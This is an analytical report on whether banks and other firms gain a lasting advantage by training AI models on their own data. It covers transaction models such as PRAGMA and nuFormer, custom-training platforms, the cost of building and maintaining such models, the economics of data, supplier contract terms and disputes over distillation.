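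The comparison was somewhat unfair to PRAGMA, because Ostroukhov and colleagues used the frozen model with a linear formula and didn't train an adapter. With the largest version, adapters improved fraud precision by 24% and product recommendations by 68% over the frozen model. But an adapter would have had to raise the money-laundering score by 89% to close the gap, so it probably wouldn't have been enough. A bank that adopts a model like PRAGMA would still need a second system that analyses activity across accounts.

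### nuFormer

Nubank's model, nuFormer, is closer in design to the models behind ChatGPT. It learns by predicting the next token in a customer's payment history. Each payment has one token for whether money came in or went out, one for the size of the amount and three for the date, followed by the description in ordinary word pieces. A payment takes about 14 tokens, a quarter of what it would take as plain text, so nuFormer's input can cover about 146 past payments instead of 37.

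After pre-training nuFormer, Braithwaite and colleagues connected it to a second network that takes 291 conventional measures as input, such as average spending and scores from credit bureaus. They then trained the two together to predict which customers would be 65 days late on a payment six months later. The combined model's AUC (presumably ROC-AUC) was 1.25% higher than that of Nubank's existing system, a set of decision trees using the same 291 measures.

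Nubank's 1.25% gain is a tenth of PRAGMA's 12.4%. Nubank's gain would raise a score of 0.80 to 0.81, and Revolut's would raise it to 0.90. This doesn't show that PRAGMA is the better model, because Nubank was deciding whether to raise existing customers' credit limits, while Revolut was predicting default in the first 12 months of use. Nubank's old system may also have been much harder to beat. Braithwaite and colleagues say that 1.25% is about three times the improvement that normally makes a difference to the business.

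They also found that conventional, hand-made measures still matter. In a smaller test, these measures alone did better than the payment history alone, and the two together did best. Adding a third source of payment records to the first two made predictions worse, because less useful payments took up space in the input.

The best evidence for nuFormer is that Nubank uses it to make credit decisions on more than 100 million customers in its main market. The model scores all of them every day, which takes about five hours on 60 A100 chips. This Week in Fintech reports that Nubank also uses nuFormer to underwrite loans in Mexico and is testing it in Colombia. Braithwaite and colleagues say nuFormer raised a long-term measure of success by 32%, as much as the bank usually gains in a year. They don't say what the measure is or how much money the gain is worth.

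PRAGMA's published results all come from historical data, which can make a model look better than it is. Nubank discovered, for example, that when customers repaid a buy-now-pay-later purchase early, its systems changed the dates on old records, which gave the model information about the future during training. Nubank's engineers now compare records with older copies to catch such changes. They also tested nuFormer on the six months after its training data ended, and it kept its lead over the old system.

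### Could a general language model do the same job?

In the most direct test, Braithwaite and colleagues replaced nuFormer's payment model with Alibaba's language model Qwen3, gave it payments written as text and trained it on the same task. They did the same with GPT-2, a much older design. They also gave nuFormer shorter histories so that they could compare all the models on similar numbers of payments.

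| Model | Payments in view | AUC relative to nuFormer with 81 payments |
|---|---|---|
| nuFormer | 28 | −0.36% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 24 | −0.41% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 24 | −0.43% |
| nuFormer | 18 | −0.45% |
| GPT-2 | 18 | −0.91% |

Qwen3 did about as well as nuFormer when both were given about the same number of payments. This contradicts PYMNTS's claim that a $1,000 transfer and a $10 transfer look nearly identical to a text model. nuFormer's main advantages are that it can take in more payment history and trains faster. The two Qwen3 versions took 3.7 and 9 times as long to train.

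The leading general models can now take inputs of a million tokens. PRAGMA's average customer has about 920 events, which would fit easily at roughly 51,000 tokens, or 55 per event. But scoring every customer this way each day would be expensive for a bank. If nuFormer reads 146 payments for each of 100 million customers, the same payments written as text would come to about 800 billion tokens a day.

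Qwen3 was also trained on Nubank's outcomes. Neither Nubank nor Revolut reports how well a leading general model without that training judges risk when given one customer's history in a prompt. It might do well on obvious cases, since its training text will have included a great deal about why people default. For now, the evidence favours training on private data for this job, but it doesn't show that the bank has to train a model from scratch.

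Revolut's results also suggest that general language ability can help. When Ostroukhov and colleagues used a ready-made text model to interpret payment descriptions, the credit PR-AUC of the 100-million-weight PRAGMA rose by another 16.1%, which would bring it level with the version ten times its size. The same change made product recommendations 6.4% worse and training about 18% slower, so they made it optional.

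### Visa and Stripe

Payment networks record less about each customer than a bank does, but they cover far more customers. *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes a Visa model, trained on billions of payments, that predicts a cardholder's next transactions. It uses three connected neural networks to process the basic facts of a payment, hundreds of extra measures and the order of payments, respectively. It improved on Visa's production system by 22% on an undisclosed measure of unusual transactions, and it was faster and more accurate than language models that Visa had fine-tuned. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Visa model that also uses signals from the payment network itself, such as response codes.

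Stripe, which processes online payments, trained its model on tens of billions of transactions. The company first used it against card testing, in which criminals make small purchases to find out which stolen cards still work. Stripe says that its detection rate for attacks on large businesses rose by 64%. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* reports a rise from 59% to 97%, so the share of attacks that Stripe missed fell from 41% to 3%. This result is more informative than any of PRAGMA's, although it lacks the rate of false alarms. Stripe's system uses recent activity by the buyer, card, device and merchant together, linked evidence of the kind that PRAGMA lacked for money laundering.

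### Language models at JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and PNC

Large banks have mostly used general language models from outside suppliers instead of training models on their own records. JPMorgan's LLM Suite, which it opened to staff in 2024, is a portal to such models. Morgan Stanley's assistant for financial advisers, launched in 2023, uses retrieval so that an OpenAI model can answer from the bank's own research. As launched, neither system depended on further training of the underlying models. Both resemble the credit-memo pilot in the first section.

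In June 2026 Bill Demchak, chief executive of PNC, an American bank with $603 billion in assets, announced an "AI factory" with the bank's own chips, data centres and language models. American Banker's *Why PNC is building its own 'AI factory'* reports that PNC will build small models for jobs such as blocking fraud and running call centres. The bank also uses open-source models and still pays outside suppliers for some work. It hasn't said whether it will train models from scratch or fine-tune existing ones, or which records it will use.

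Demchak's main argument was that any productivity AI brings to a bank "can be taken away by the cost of tokens". A bank can avoid that cost by running an unmodified open-weight model on its own chips, so PNC's plan is weak evidence that training on private data is worth the expense. JPMorgan and Bank of America also own data centres, but that doesn't show what they train there.

Revolut uses language models alongside PRAGMA. According to Nebius' *Revolut on the Inference Frontier*, the company runs AI agents that investigate financial crime and a chat system that handles up to 1.2 million support tickets a month. PRAGMA can't do either job because it doesn't produce language. *We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI* (Hale, 2026) reports that Revolut used Anthropic's Claude for programming until it switched, again because of cost, to models it hosts itself. Even a bank with its own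 foundation model still needs language models, and may care more about their price than about who trained them.

### What the models replace, and what the law allows

PRAGMA and nuFormer mostly replace older prediction systems. Before PRAGMA, Revolut had a separate model for each task, and when it entered a new market, its analysts could spend months choosing the inputs. NVIDIA says development takes a third to a fifth as long with a shared model. These savings are value from private data, but little of the money would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Anthropic, because banks were predicting defaults from their own records long before ChatGPT.

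Lending is also subject to rules that don't apply to coding assistants. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Krog argues in *PRAGMA solves half the problem* that European data-protection law and the EU's AI Act also require reasons that an applicant can understand and contest, and that PRAGMA can't supply such reasons.

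Krog's objection is serious, though it also applies to some extent to older systems, since few people could follow hundreds of decision trees. But each input to those trees has a name, so the bank can tell an applicant that two missed payments counted against her. PRAGMA turns a customer's history into a long list of unnamed numbers. The bank could remove groups of events and see how the score changes, but it might learn only that the applicant's card payments in March looked risky, which she could hardly check or correct. Nubank's use of nuFormer shows that the problem doesn't rule out such models everywhere.

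Discrimination may be harder to detect. The same American law bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion or national origin, among other things. A bank can leave those facts out of the model's data, but payments to a mosque, a fertility clinic or relatives abroad may reveal them, and a model that reads raw histories could learn to use them without anyone noticing. The main results for PRAGMA and nuFormer are averages over all customers, so they don't show whether the models make more mistakes about some groups than others.

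Ostroukhov and colleagues acknowledge that regulation limits which inputs a bank may use for some decisions. Profile data, which includes the customer's region, raised the smallest PRAGMA model's credit PR-AUC by 31.8%, so a bank that had to drop some of it would probably lose part of that gain. The EU's AI Act classes systems that judge individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those that detect financial fraud. European banks may find it easier to use these models to block suspicious payments than to decide who gets a loan.

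## What a custom model costs and who sells it

PNC plans to run language models on its own chips because its chief executive worries about the cost of tokens. A firm that also trains its own model has to pay for training software, usable data, people who know how to train models, and computing. Suppliers sell these separately or in bundles, and published prices usually cover only some of them. A published price like $100,000 or $450,000 can therefore be a small part of the total cost.

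### Mistral Forge

Mistral launched Forge, a platform for training custom models, on March 17, 2026. Companies and governments can use it to continue a model's original training on their internal documents, fine-tune it on examples of good work, and improve it with reinforcement learning. According to VentureBeat, customers pay a licence fee for the platform. They can pay extra for help with preparing data and for "forward-deployed scientists", Mistral researchers who work alongside the customer's staff. Customers who train on their own chips pay Mistral nothing for computing. Mistral doesn't advertise a price, and its *Forge* product page invites customers to talk to an expert.

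If the bank in the credit-memo pilot bought a licence, it would get software for generating extra training examples, training the model, testing it and tracking versions. It would still have to match old memos with the filings behind them, write a rubric and find the chips. Business Ghana's *Mistral bets on build your own AI* reports that Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, said firms usually don't know how to build the right tests or how much data they need. That fits the earlier finding that only five of 20 teams running AI agents had built a test set. Many customers may therefore get more value from the scientists than from the software.

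Salamanca told VentureBeat that Forge also contains the training recipes behind Mistral's own flagship models, while free tools offer only generic ones. Outsiders can't compare Mistral's recipes with the free ones, but those have improved since then. In August, Thomson Reuters published a long account of how it trained Thomson, intended for other institutions to copy.

A customer can run Forge entirely in its own data centre, so Mistral never sees the data. This matters to a hedge fund that won't put its trading code on anyone's cloud. At launch, Forge worked only with Mistral's own models, but support for other open-weight models was planned. Business Ghana reports that customers can train models "from scratch" or build on Mistral's open-weight models. Building on an existing model is far cheaper, and most customers probably do that.

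Mistral names the chip-equipment maker ASML, the telecoms company Ericsson, the European Space Agency, the consultancy Reply and two Singapore government agencies, DSO and HTX, as customers or partners. ASML also led Mistral's funding round in September 2025, so its business is weaker evidence of demand than Ericsson's. Mistral advertises more than 100 custom models in production but doesn't say how many were built with Forge.

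Salamanca gave VentureBeat three examples of the benefits. Ericsson wanted to translate old code written in an internal language, a job that took a year by hand and required six months of training for each engineer. A public institution wanted to fill gaps in damaged ancient manuscripts. An unnamed hedge fund wanted a model for its private programming language, so Mistral helped it write tests and then trained a model to do better on them.

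Training is worth trying in these cases because general models can't have seen much of the material. But Mistral gives no scores or costs for any of them, and it doesn't say how well a general model would have done with the language's manual in its input. Ericsson or the hedge fund would need that comparison before deciding to train.

### Amazon, Microsoft and the training platforms

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had launched a similar service, Nova Forge, in December 2025. A CNBC report republished by Newsio puts the price at $100,000 a year. Customers supply their own data and pay separately for computing and any help from Amazon's engineers. Salamanca's claim that no competitor sold embedded scientists with its platform therefore seems overstated.

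The subscription includes an unfinished version of a Nova model and some of Amazon's training data, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* documentation. Both are otherwise hard to get, and Google used this kind of data to protect Gemini's general skills. AWS also says that a custom Nova model costs the same to use on demand as an ordinary one, so a customer with little work for it doesn't have to pay for idle chips.

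Customers may find it harder to leave AWS. It promises them that every model they build "stays yours", but Info-Tech Research Group points out that the documentation describes no way to export the weights. A bank might own its custom Nova model but be able to run it only on AWS. AWS now also offers training for open-weight models, including Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1 (Amazon, 2026) and customers can run on their own hardware.

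The evidence that Nova Forge works comes mainly from testimonials. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries says on AWS's sales page that its custom Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points at producing equivalent function calls and by 16 at writing new code. That is a large gain on a private codebase, but GlobalFoundries doesn't say whether Claude had the relevant code in its input, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

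Amazon also has a reason to push customisation. Few businesses choose its general model, Nova, first, but Amazon can still sell them a way to make a better one. Newsio reports that in mid-2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures put Nova's share of the business market for language models below 5%, against 32% for Anthropic.

Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft keeps its deepest customisation for its own MAI models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes one of these models, which has a trillion weights and uses 35 billion of them for each token.

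Other companies sell the tools for training a model but provide less help. Fireworks AI's *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work* describes a platform that trains a model and runs the finished version, so the customer doesn't have to move it. Thinking Machines' Tinker service leaves more to the customer, who writes the training code while the company runs it on its chips. Both suit firms that already employ researchers, as Harvey does, and are less useful to a bank that would need Mistral's scientists.

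Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral still build general models while selling customisation. Amazon has Ergo, Microsoft has MAI-Thinking-1, and Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4, its largest model so far, in October 2026. They have good reason to continue, because a custom model gets most of its ability from its base model, and customers won't pay to train an outdated base.

### One training run and a whole programme

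The final training run for Thomson took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in chips, according to Chen and colleagues. The whole project cost about $40 million, nearly 90 times as much. The $40 million includes staff, all the computing, experts' pay and work with partner companies.

The team already knew that the procedure for the final run would work. Most of the $40 million went into finding that procedure and building the systems to carry it out. For example, the team used chips and researchers' time on gentler training methods that failed.

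LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports that the model took two years to develop. Hundreds of experts helped choose what to train it to do, wrote many thousands of sample answers and compared its output with that of rival models. The technical team never had more than three dozen people or 368 Nvidia B200 chips, which is small for an AI developer but large for a typical law firm or regional bank.

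A second model should be much cheaper. Most of the $40 million went on research and infrastructure that Thomson Reuters can reuse, and only three months passed between its first experiments with Qwen3.5 and the finished model. Jonathan Schwarz, who led the project, told reporters that the "model factory" mattered more than the model. But Thomson Reuters hasn't published the full cost of the next one, which is presumably between $450,000 and $40 million. Neither figure includes the original training of Qwen, which Alibaba paid for before publishing the weights.

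Harvey has not published a budget, but it reports using about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours. Thomson's run cost about $2.40 per chip-hour if it used all 368 chips. At $2.40 to $5 per chip-hour, Harvey's chips would have cost $0.5 million to $1.1 million.

The lawyers may have cost more than the chips. If each of Tenet's roughly 1,750 simulated matters took a lawyer ten hours at $150 an hour, which is only a guess, their time would have cost about $2.6 million. Harvey also paid for its own researchers and for experiments with other models, so the cost of the chips alone is a poor guide to what another firm would spend.

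### When a custom model pays for itself

If a firm trains a model to save money, it can estimate how many tasks the model must do to recover the cost:

number of tasks = fixed cost / (rented cost per task − own cost per task)

Suppose a task costs $50 with a rented general model and $5 with the firm's own. The $5 is close to Tenet's $5.92 per task on Harvey's legal benchmark, LAB. The ten-to-one ratio is close to what Harvey reported for its model that extracts facts into tables, but that is a different job, so a firm might not get both figures on the same task. At these costs, the firm saves $45 per task, so it recovers $450,000 after 10,000 tasks and $40 million after about 889,000.

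It also has to do those tasks before the model goes out of date. The table assumes a steady amount of work and compares model lifetimes of 6 and 18 months. In the cases where the rented price falls, it starts at $50 and drops to $25 after six months and $12.50 after a year.

| Fixed cost | Lifetime | Rented price | Tasks needed in all | Tasks needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $450,000 | 6 months | $50 | 10,000 | 1,700 |
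| $450,000 | 18 months | $50 throughout | 10,000 | 560 |
| $450,000 | 18 months | Halves every 6 months | 18,600 | 1,030 |
| $40 million | 6 months | $50 | 889,000 | 148,000 |
| $40 million | 18 months | $50 throughout | 889,000 | 49,000 |
| $40 million | 18 months | Halves every 6 months | 1,655,000 | 92,000 |

Using the model for longer helps much less when rental prices fall. With halving prices, the firm makes 62% of its savings in the first six months and only 10% in the last six. If prices halved every three months, as Nadella said token prices do, renting would cost about $3 per task after a year, and the firm would do better to switch back to renting. Its own running costs would probably fall too, since cheaper chips and better software help anyone who runs a model, but the firm can't recover what it spent on training.

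The $50 is the least certain number in the example. On a later version of Harvey's test, Meta's Muse Ember cost $0.12 per task and met every criterion in a quarter of the tasks. A firm that could do its work with a rented model at that price would never recover what it spent on a custom model that costs $5 per task.

The formula can also count savings from switching models as savings from training. Kimi K3, Tenet's base model, already cost only $5.62 per task. A firm paying $50 per task for a closed model could save over $44 by switching to Kimi K3 without training anything. Harvey's training made each attempt slightly more expensive, so it can recover its cost only through better work.

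It arguably does. Kimi K3 met every criterion in 10.8% of the tasks, at a cost of about $52 per fully completed task. Tenet did so in 19.7%, at about $30 each. Training therefore saved $22 per completed task, so a $450,000 run would pay for itself after about 20,500 completed tasks. That would take 104,000 attempts, ten times as many as in the first calculation. The estimate leaves out the lawyer's fee for checking which tasks the model completed, which might be far more than $22.

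For some firms, avoided losses matter more than cost per task. If a better credit memo stopped the bank from losing $10 million on one bad loan, the saving would pay for a $450,000 run 22 times over. But the bank would have to show that a general model with the same documents would have missed the problem, and it might wait years for enough defaults to tell.

### The cost of keeping it going

The Next Web wrote that owning a model turns a variable cost into a fixed one. This is only partly true of Tenet, which still costs nearly $6 per task to run, but it fairly describes a firm that reserves its own chips. Only firms with a lot of work benefit from a fixed cost.

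Applied Compute, which trained Harvey's table model, reports that a compressed Kimi K3 runs well on two machines with B300 chips, while an uncompressed one needs four. With eight chips in each machine, the compressed version needs 16, which cost about $28,000 a month at $2.40 per chip-hour, even if nobody uses them. That would be $2.80 per task for a firm with 10,000 tasks a month, but $50 per task for a firm with 560, as much as it would have paid in rent. The second row of the table therefore holds only if the firm can share chips with others or use a much smaller model. Chen and colleagues also count the price and availability of such hardware among the costs that remain when a firm owns its model.

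Then better base models come out. Thomson Reuters changed its base model nearly six times in two years, according to LawNext, or about once every four months. Some of those changes came before it had a product to maintain, but the pace still suggests that a six-month lifetime is realistic. A bank that trained one of Mistral's models when Forge launched in March would have had to decide by October whether to start again with Mistral Large 4.

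tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* sets out the choice: retrain on the new base, keep using the old model, or go back to a general model with good prompts. The tuned model's lead over the newest general model tends to shrink with each release, while the cost of maintaining it doesn't. The firm may not control the timing either. According to the same blog post, Microsoft's Azure cloud guarantees a model version for at least 12 months and can give as little as 60 days' notice of its retirement. A tuning project that took six months would use up half of the guaranteed period.

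Firms that insist on open weights may also start with a weaker model. Amazon tested Ergo on private tasks from its own businesses, such as retail and chip design. Ergo scored 65.4, the best of the open-weight models in the comparison, but the closed models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 80.8 and 85.3. If a bank's work resembled Amazon's, training would have to add at least 15 points to Ergo's score before the bank gained anything over renting a closed model.

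To find out, the bank has to repeat its private evaluation. Under the credit-memo pilot's formula, that takes about 196 graded items. If an expert needed half an hour for each and cost $100 an hour, testing one model would cost $9,800, and testing three candidates every quarter would cost about $118,000 a year. A firm that rents a model should run these tests too, so a custom model adds to the testing cost only when retraining requires more rounds. Mistral's Forge includes tools for detecting a drop in performance and restoring an earlier version, which should make the extra rounds easier, but the bank would still need the experts.

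Staff are probably the largest continuing cost. If a team of 36, the upper limit for Thomson, cost $400,000 per person per year, the firm would have to save $45 on each of 320,000 tasks a year to cover it. Covering two training runs at $450,000 each would take only 20,000 tasks. A team of five would take about 44,000 tasks a year, and a firm that only trains adapters on someone else's platform might need even fewer people.

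Open weights can also carry licence costs. The Next Web reports that under Kimi K3's licence, companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Harvey's annualised revenue is over $350 million, so it may need such an agreement if its product counts as selling access to a model.

All this favours companies that can spread the cost over many customers. A bank that writes 5,000 credit memos a year would need 178 years to recover $40 million at $45 a memo. Thomson Reuters is first using its Thomson model where the number of tasks is high, in a feature of its legal product CoCounsel that extracts information from large sets of documents. It will use other companies' models wherever they do better.

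Such a bank would do better to adapt a model that another company has already specialised. Thomson Reuters has begun talking to large law firms and corporations about licensing its Thomson model, and some of the law firms want to train it further on their own data. Those firms would avoid most of the $40 million, but their rivals could license the same model, so any advantage would have to come from what each firm added.

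## When proprietary data gives a lasting advantage

Like law firms that license the same Thomson model, banks that rent the same general models need something of their own to get ahead. Private data can provide it, but it protects a bank's profits for long only under certain conditions:

- The data improves a decision on which the bank makes or loses a lot of money.
- Rivals can't get a substitute that works nearly as well.
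- A large collection is worth much more than a modest one, since rivals could otherwise soon gather enough.
- The bank can use the data without passing its value to suppliers or competitors.

Data that fails one of these tests may still be worth using. Searchable old memos might save analysts hours a week, even if every bank has them.

### How soon the value levels off

Suppose 3% of a bank's borrowers default. An estimate of that rate from 10,000 loans is typically off by about 0.17 percentage points, and one from a million loans by about 0.017. A hundred times as much data makes the estimate ten times as precise. But few lending decisions depend on the difference between 3.0% and 3.2%, so a small bank already has most of the data it needs for ordinary borrowers.

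A very large history is worth most for rare cases, such as unusual borrowers and new kinds of fraud. If one borrower in 10,000 runs a seasonal ferry company, the bank with a million loans has only 100 of them. Its estimate of their default risk is typically off by 1.7 percentage points, so it can't reliably tell a 3% risk from a 5% one. A lender with 100 million loans would have 10,000 such borrowers and could tell the two apart.

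The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright apply similar reasoning to products in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020). A smart thermostat needs only a few days to learn when a household likes the heating on, so a maker with years of customer data has little lead over a newcomer. Driver-assistance systems benefit from more data for much longer.

In a later paper, *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning across customers from learning about the same customer over time. A bank learns across customers when old defaults help it judge a new applicant, and a rival can catch up once it has enough defaults of its own. A bank learns about the same customer when it follows a shop's takings for ten years, and it may then offer the owner a better loan than a bank that has never seen the accounts. A rival with far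 more customers still lacks that history, but the history helps the first bank only with customers it already has.

### Data that many firms can use at once

Data is nonrival, meaning that any number of firms can use it at once. Many banks, for example, can learn from the same loan records. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, show that sharing data widely therefore raises output, but that a firm that owns data may hoard it for fear that a competitor will use it to take the firm's place. In their model, giving consumers ownership of the data leads to a nearly ideal result, because consumers weigh their privacy against what they could earn by selling the same data to many firms.

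Ten banks that each lend to 100 ferry companies could pool their records and cut the typical error from 1.7 points to about 0.5. All ten would lend better, but none would gain an edge over the others. Total value would rise, while the profit each bank made from its data might fall. Visa and Stripe already learn from payments across many banks and shops, so they have something close to such a pool.

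### A bank's payments, memos and judgement

Of the three things a bank might train on, its transaction history comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Results from PRAGMA and nuFormer suggest that training on it improves decisions about default and fraud. The bank also learns the outcomes at little extra cost because, as Forrester's *Banks Are Building Private Models, But The Model Is Not The Moat* points out, its records already include repayments, defaults and disputed payments. And it can train on the history in-house, so no supplier has to see the data.

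Substitutes for a bank's private data weaken the advantage it gives. Credit bureaus sell repayment records from many lenders, and FICO, known for its American credit scores, offers its own transaction model, which a small bank could rent to get part of the benefit. In the European Union, customers can also tell their bank to share payment data with a rival, though the rival has to win them over one at a time. A bank's own records are also incomplete, because it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Some banks can't make full use of the data they have. Forrester notes that at many of them, customer data still arrives in overnight batches.

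Old credit memos give a bank less of an advantage. They concern large decisions, but they record the analyst's argument, not the loan's outcome, so the bank has to link each memo to what happened next. It may also have few failures to learn from, since a bank that writes 5,000 memos a year and sees 2% of the loans default gets only 100. Rivals' memos are also similar, because their analysts have similar training and several banks often lend to the same large company and read the same accounts.

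A bank's memos about small private firms are harder to replace, because the bank may be the only lender that has seen those firms' books. But that advantage comes from facts about particular borrowers, which the bank can give to any model by retrieval.

The unwritten judgement of the bank's staff is the hardest to assess. In an essay that PPC Land quotes at length, Nadella compares it with what the economist Friedrich Hayek described as "the knowledge of time, place, and circumstance". Rivals can't copy this judgement while it is unwritten, but they can hire the staff who have it. Recording it makes it useful to a model but also much easier to steal. A departing employee could pass on a file of 10,000 annotated corrections in a minute, giving a rival what it would otherwise need years to learn.

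### How a model's maker and a bank might split the revenue

Even excellent data may bring the bank only part of the gain if it relies on someone else's general model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, treat this as a bargain between a generalist, who builds the general model, and a specialist, who adapts it. The two first agree that the generalist will get a share δ of the revenue. The generalist then develops the model to a performance level α₀, and the specialist raises it to α₁. In the simplest version, the revenue equals α₁ and each side's costs rise with the square of what it contributes:

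Generalist's profit = δα₁ − c₀α₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)α₁ − c₁(α₁ − α₀)²

Here c₀ and c₁ set how expensive improvement is for each side. The specialist moves last and keeps improving the model until the next bit of improvement would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. The generalist stops at the same point with its own share. This gives:

α₀ = δ/(2c₀) and α₁ − α₀ = (1 − δ)/(2c₁)

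In other words, each side invests in proportion to the share it will keep, and invests less if improvement is expensive for it.

As an invented example, suppose c₀ is 1/60 for the AI company and c₁ is 1/120 for the bank, with amounts in millions of dollars. The bank's data lets it achieve the same improvement at half the cost.

| AI company's share | Revenue from its work | Revenue the bank adds | AI company's profit | Bank's profit |
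|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Two-thirds | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| One-third | 10 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| None | 0 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

An AI company that could set the revenue split on its own would take two-thirds and earn $20 million. If it took all the revenue, the bank would have no reason to adapt the model, and the company would earn only $15 million. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which lets outside developers sell iPhone apps and keeps part of the proceeds.

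When c₁ is below c₀, the best share for an all-powerful generalist is c₀/(2c₀ − c₁), which is less than 1. If improving the product costs the bank at least as much as it costs the AI company, the company does best by taking everything. So in this model, private data helps the bank by making it better than the AI company at improving the product. Even unusual data might not do that if it is expensive for the bank to clean and train on.

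The last row of the table shows a flaw in the simple version. The bank does all the work and earns the most, because its costs depend only on how much it adds, not on how good the AI model was to begin with. A real bank that started from nothing would have to spend far more. The simple version also assumes that there is only one AI company and that the two sides share revenue, while most suppliers charge by the token. A second company with an equally good AI model would help the bank. Leakage, which the simple version leaves out, would help the AI company, because the company would learn to make the bank's improvements itself.

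Laufer and colleagues extend the game to many specialists who can use the same general model. They call those who improve it contributors, those who use it unchanged free-riders and those who don't adopt it abstainers. A specialist free-rides if its share of the revenue from the unimproved model covers its fixed costs but a small improvement would cost more than it brings in. It contributes if the small improvement would also bring in more than it costs. A bank might contribute when it predicts defaults and free-ride when it drafts memos, if a general model with retrieval already drafts them well.

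### What suppliers promise about customers' data

In warning about paying twice, Nadella assumes that suppliers learn from their customers' prompts and corrections. Standard contracts forbid this by default. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement says the company won't use customers' content to develop or improve its services unless they explicitly agree. Anthropic's commercial terms say that it "may not train models on Customer Content", according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Nadella's essay doesn't measure how much knowledge leaks in practice, as PPC Land notes, so the size of the problem is unknown.

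When HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, connected its customer database to Claude, its documentation said Anthropic wouldn't train on the shared data except in specific cases, such as when customers choose to give feedback. An analyst who marks a draft as wrong and explains why may therefore give Anthropic the kind of correction Nadella wants firms to keep.

Compensation for a broken promise can also be limited. OpenAI's agreement caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If a bank paid $2 million a year and lost know-how worth $20 million through an ordinary mistake, it could recover at most a tenth of the loss. Large banks can probably negotiate better terms.

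A supplier can also leak prompts that it has stored but never trained on. AI companies may store them to detect misuse, including by criminals who have stolen a customer's login. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that stores the monitoring data in a cloud that the customer controls. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, including financial firms, and promised eligible customers that it would retain none of their data from Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that by late November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

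Customers have also forced changes at companies that resell AI features. In July, HubSpot withdrew new terms within four days of publishing them, after customers asked how a setting for AI training interacted with another setting that fed a shared commercial dataset. These cases suggest that a bank can do a good deal to keep its data in-house, but it has to read the contract for each product its staff use, not just the one with the AI company.

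### Recreating a bank's expertise without the bank

AI companies can also try to do without the bank's data. Anthropic and OpenAI want more data from finance, biotech and energy to develop AI that surpasses people in those fields, according to The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data*, but many firms don't want to provide it. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that a major American financial services company, a large utility and a business software company have turned down such requests, and that the AI companies are looking for ways to acquire expertise without firms sharing their data.

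An AI company can pay experts to recreate the work instead of buying a bank's credit memos. If a former credit analyst needs 20 hours to invent a borrower, write a good memo and draw up a rubric, 2,000 such cases would cost $6 million at $150 an hour. The company should therefore pay no more than roughly that for the bank's memos as general teaching material, however much they are worth to the bank. It can also spread the cost over every bank that rents its model.

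Synthetic data makes this even cheaper, since a model could generate fictional borrowers with odd leases or misleading accounts. But neither hired experts nor synthetic data can supply real outcomes. If an expert invents 10,000 ferry companies and decides which of them default, a model trained on them learns only the expert's beliefs about ferry companies. Both methods could therefore reduce the value of old memos far more than the value of a payment history, which records what borrowers actually did.

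Unwritten judgement falls between the two. A retired analyst from any bank can explain how to spot an implausible forecast, but only someone who worked at a particular bank can explain why its committee distrusts a certain developer in Leeds, and that person may owe the bank confidentiality.

### The dispute over distillation

Nadella expects firms to demand the right to distil, meaning to train their own models on a general model's output. A bank could have a general model draft 2,000 memos and train a small open-weight model to imitate them. At $50 per memo, the drafts would cost $100,000, and the bank might then stop renting the general model for that job.

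Under OpenAI's agreement, customers own the outputs but, with some exceptions, may not use them to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) listed two exceptions. Customers could build models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as they didn't distribute them, and they could fine-tune OpenAI's own models. The permission to fine-tune is much less useful now that OpenAI is ending its self-serve fine-tuning service. Anthropic's terms also forbid customers to train competing models without its approval.

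It is unclear whether a bank's in-house memo-writing model would count as a competitor. OpenAI now sells a product for bankers, so the bank can't safely assume that its model wouldn't count. The same doubt applies to the learning loop that Nadella recommends. If an analyst corrects a draft from GPT-6 Astra and the bank trains an open-weight model on the result, much of the training text is still OpenAI's output. The bank could avoid the problem by keeping only the analyst's comments, or by having an open-weight model with a suitable licence write the drafts, but it would lose some of the stronger model's benefit.

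AI companies give several reasons for the ban. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), companies use networks of fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of leading models at a fraction of the time and cost, then release the copies without equally strong safeguards. Anthropic worries that people could use these copies to cause serious harm in biology and cybersecurity. It also says distillation has helped overseas AI developers keep pace with American ones. Early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%.

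The safety argument is strong for a general model with advanced hacking skills, but weak for a small model that only writes credit memos. The commercial argument applies to both, because if customers could buy $100,000 worth of examples and leave, AI companies would struggle to recover the cost of training and might charge more or train less.

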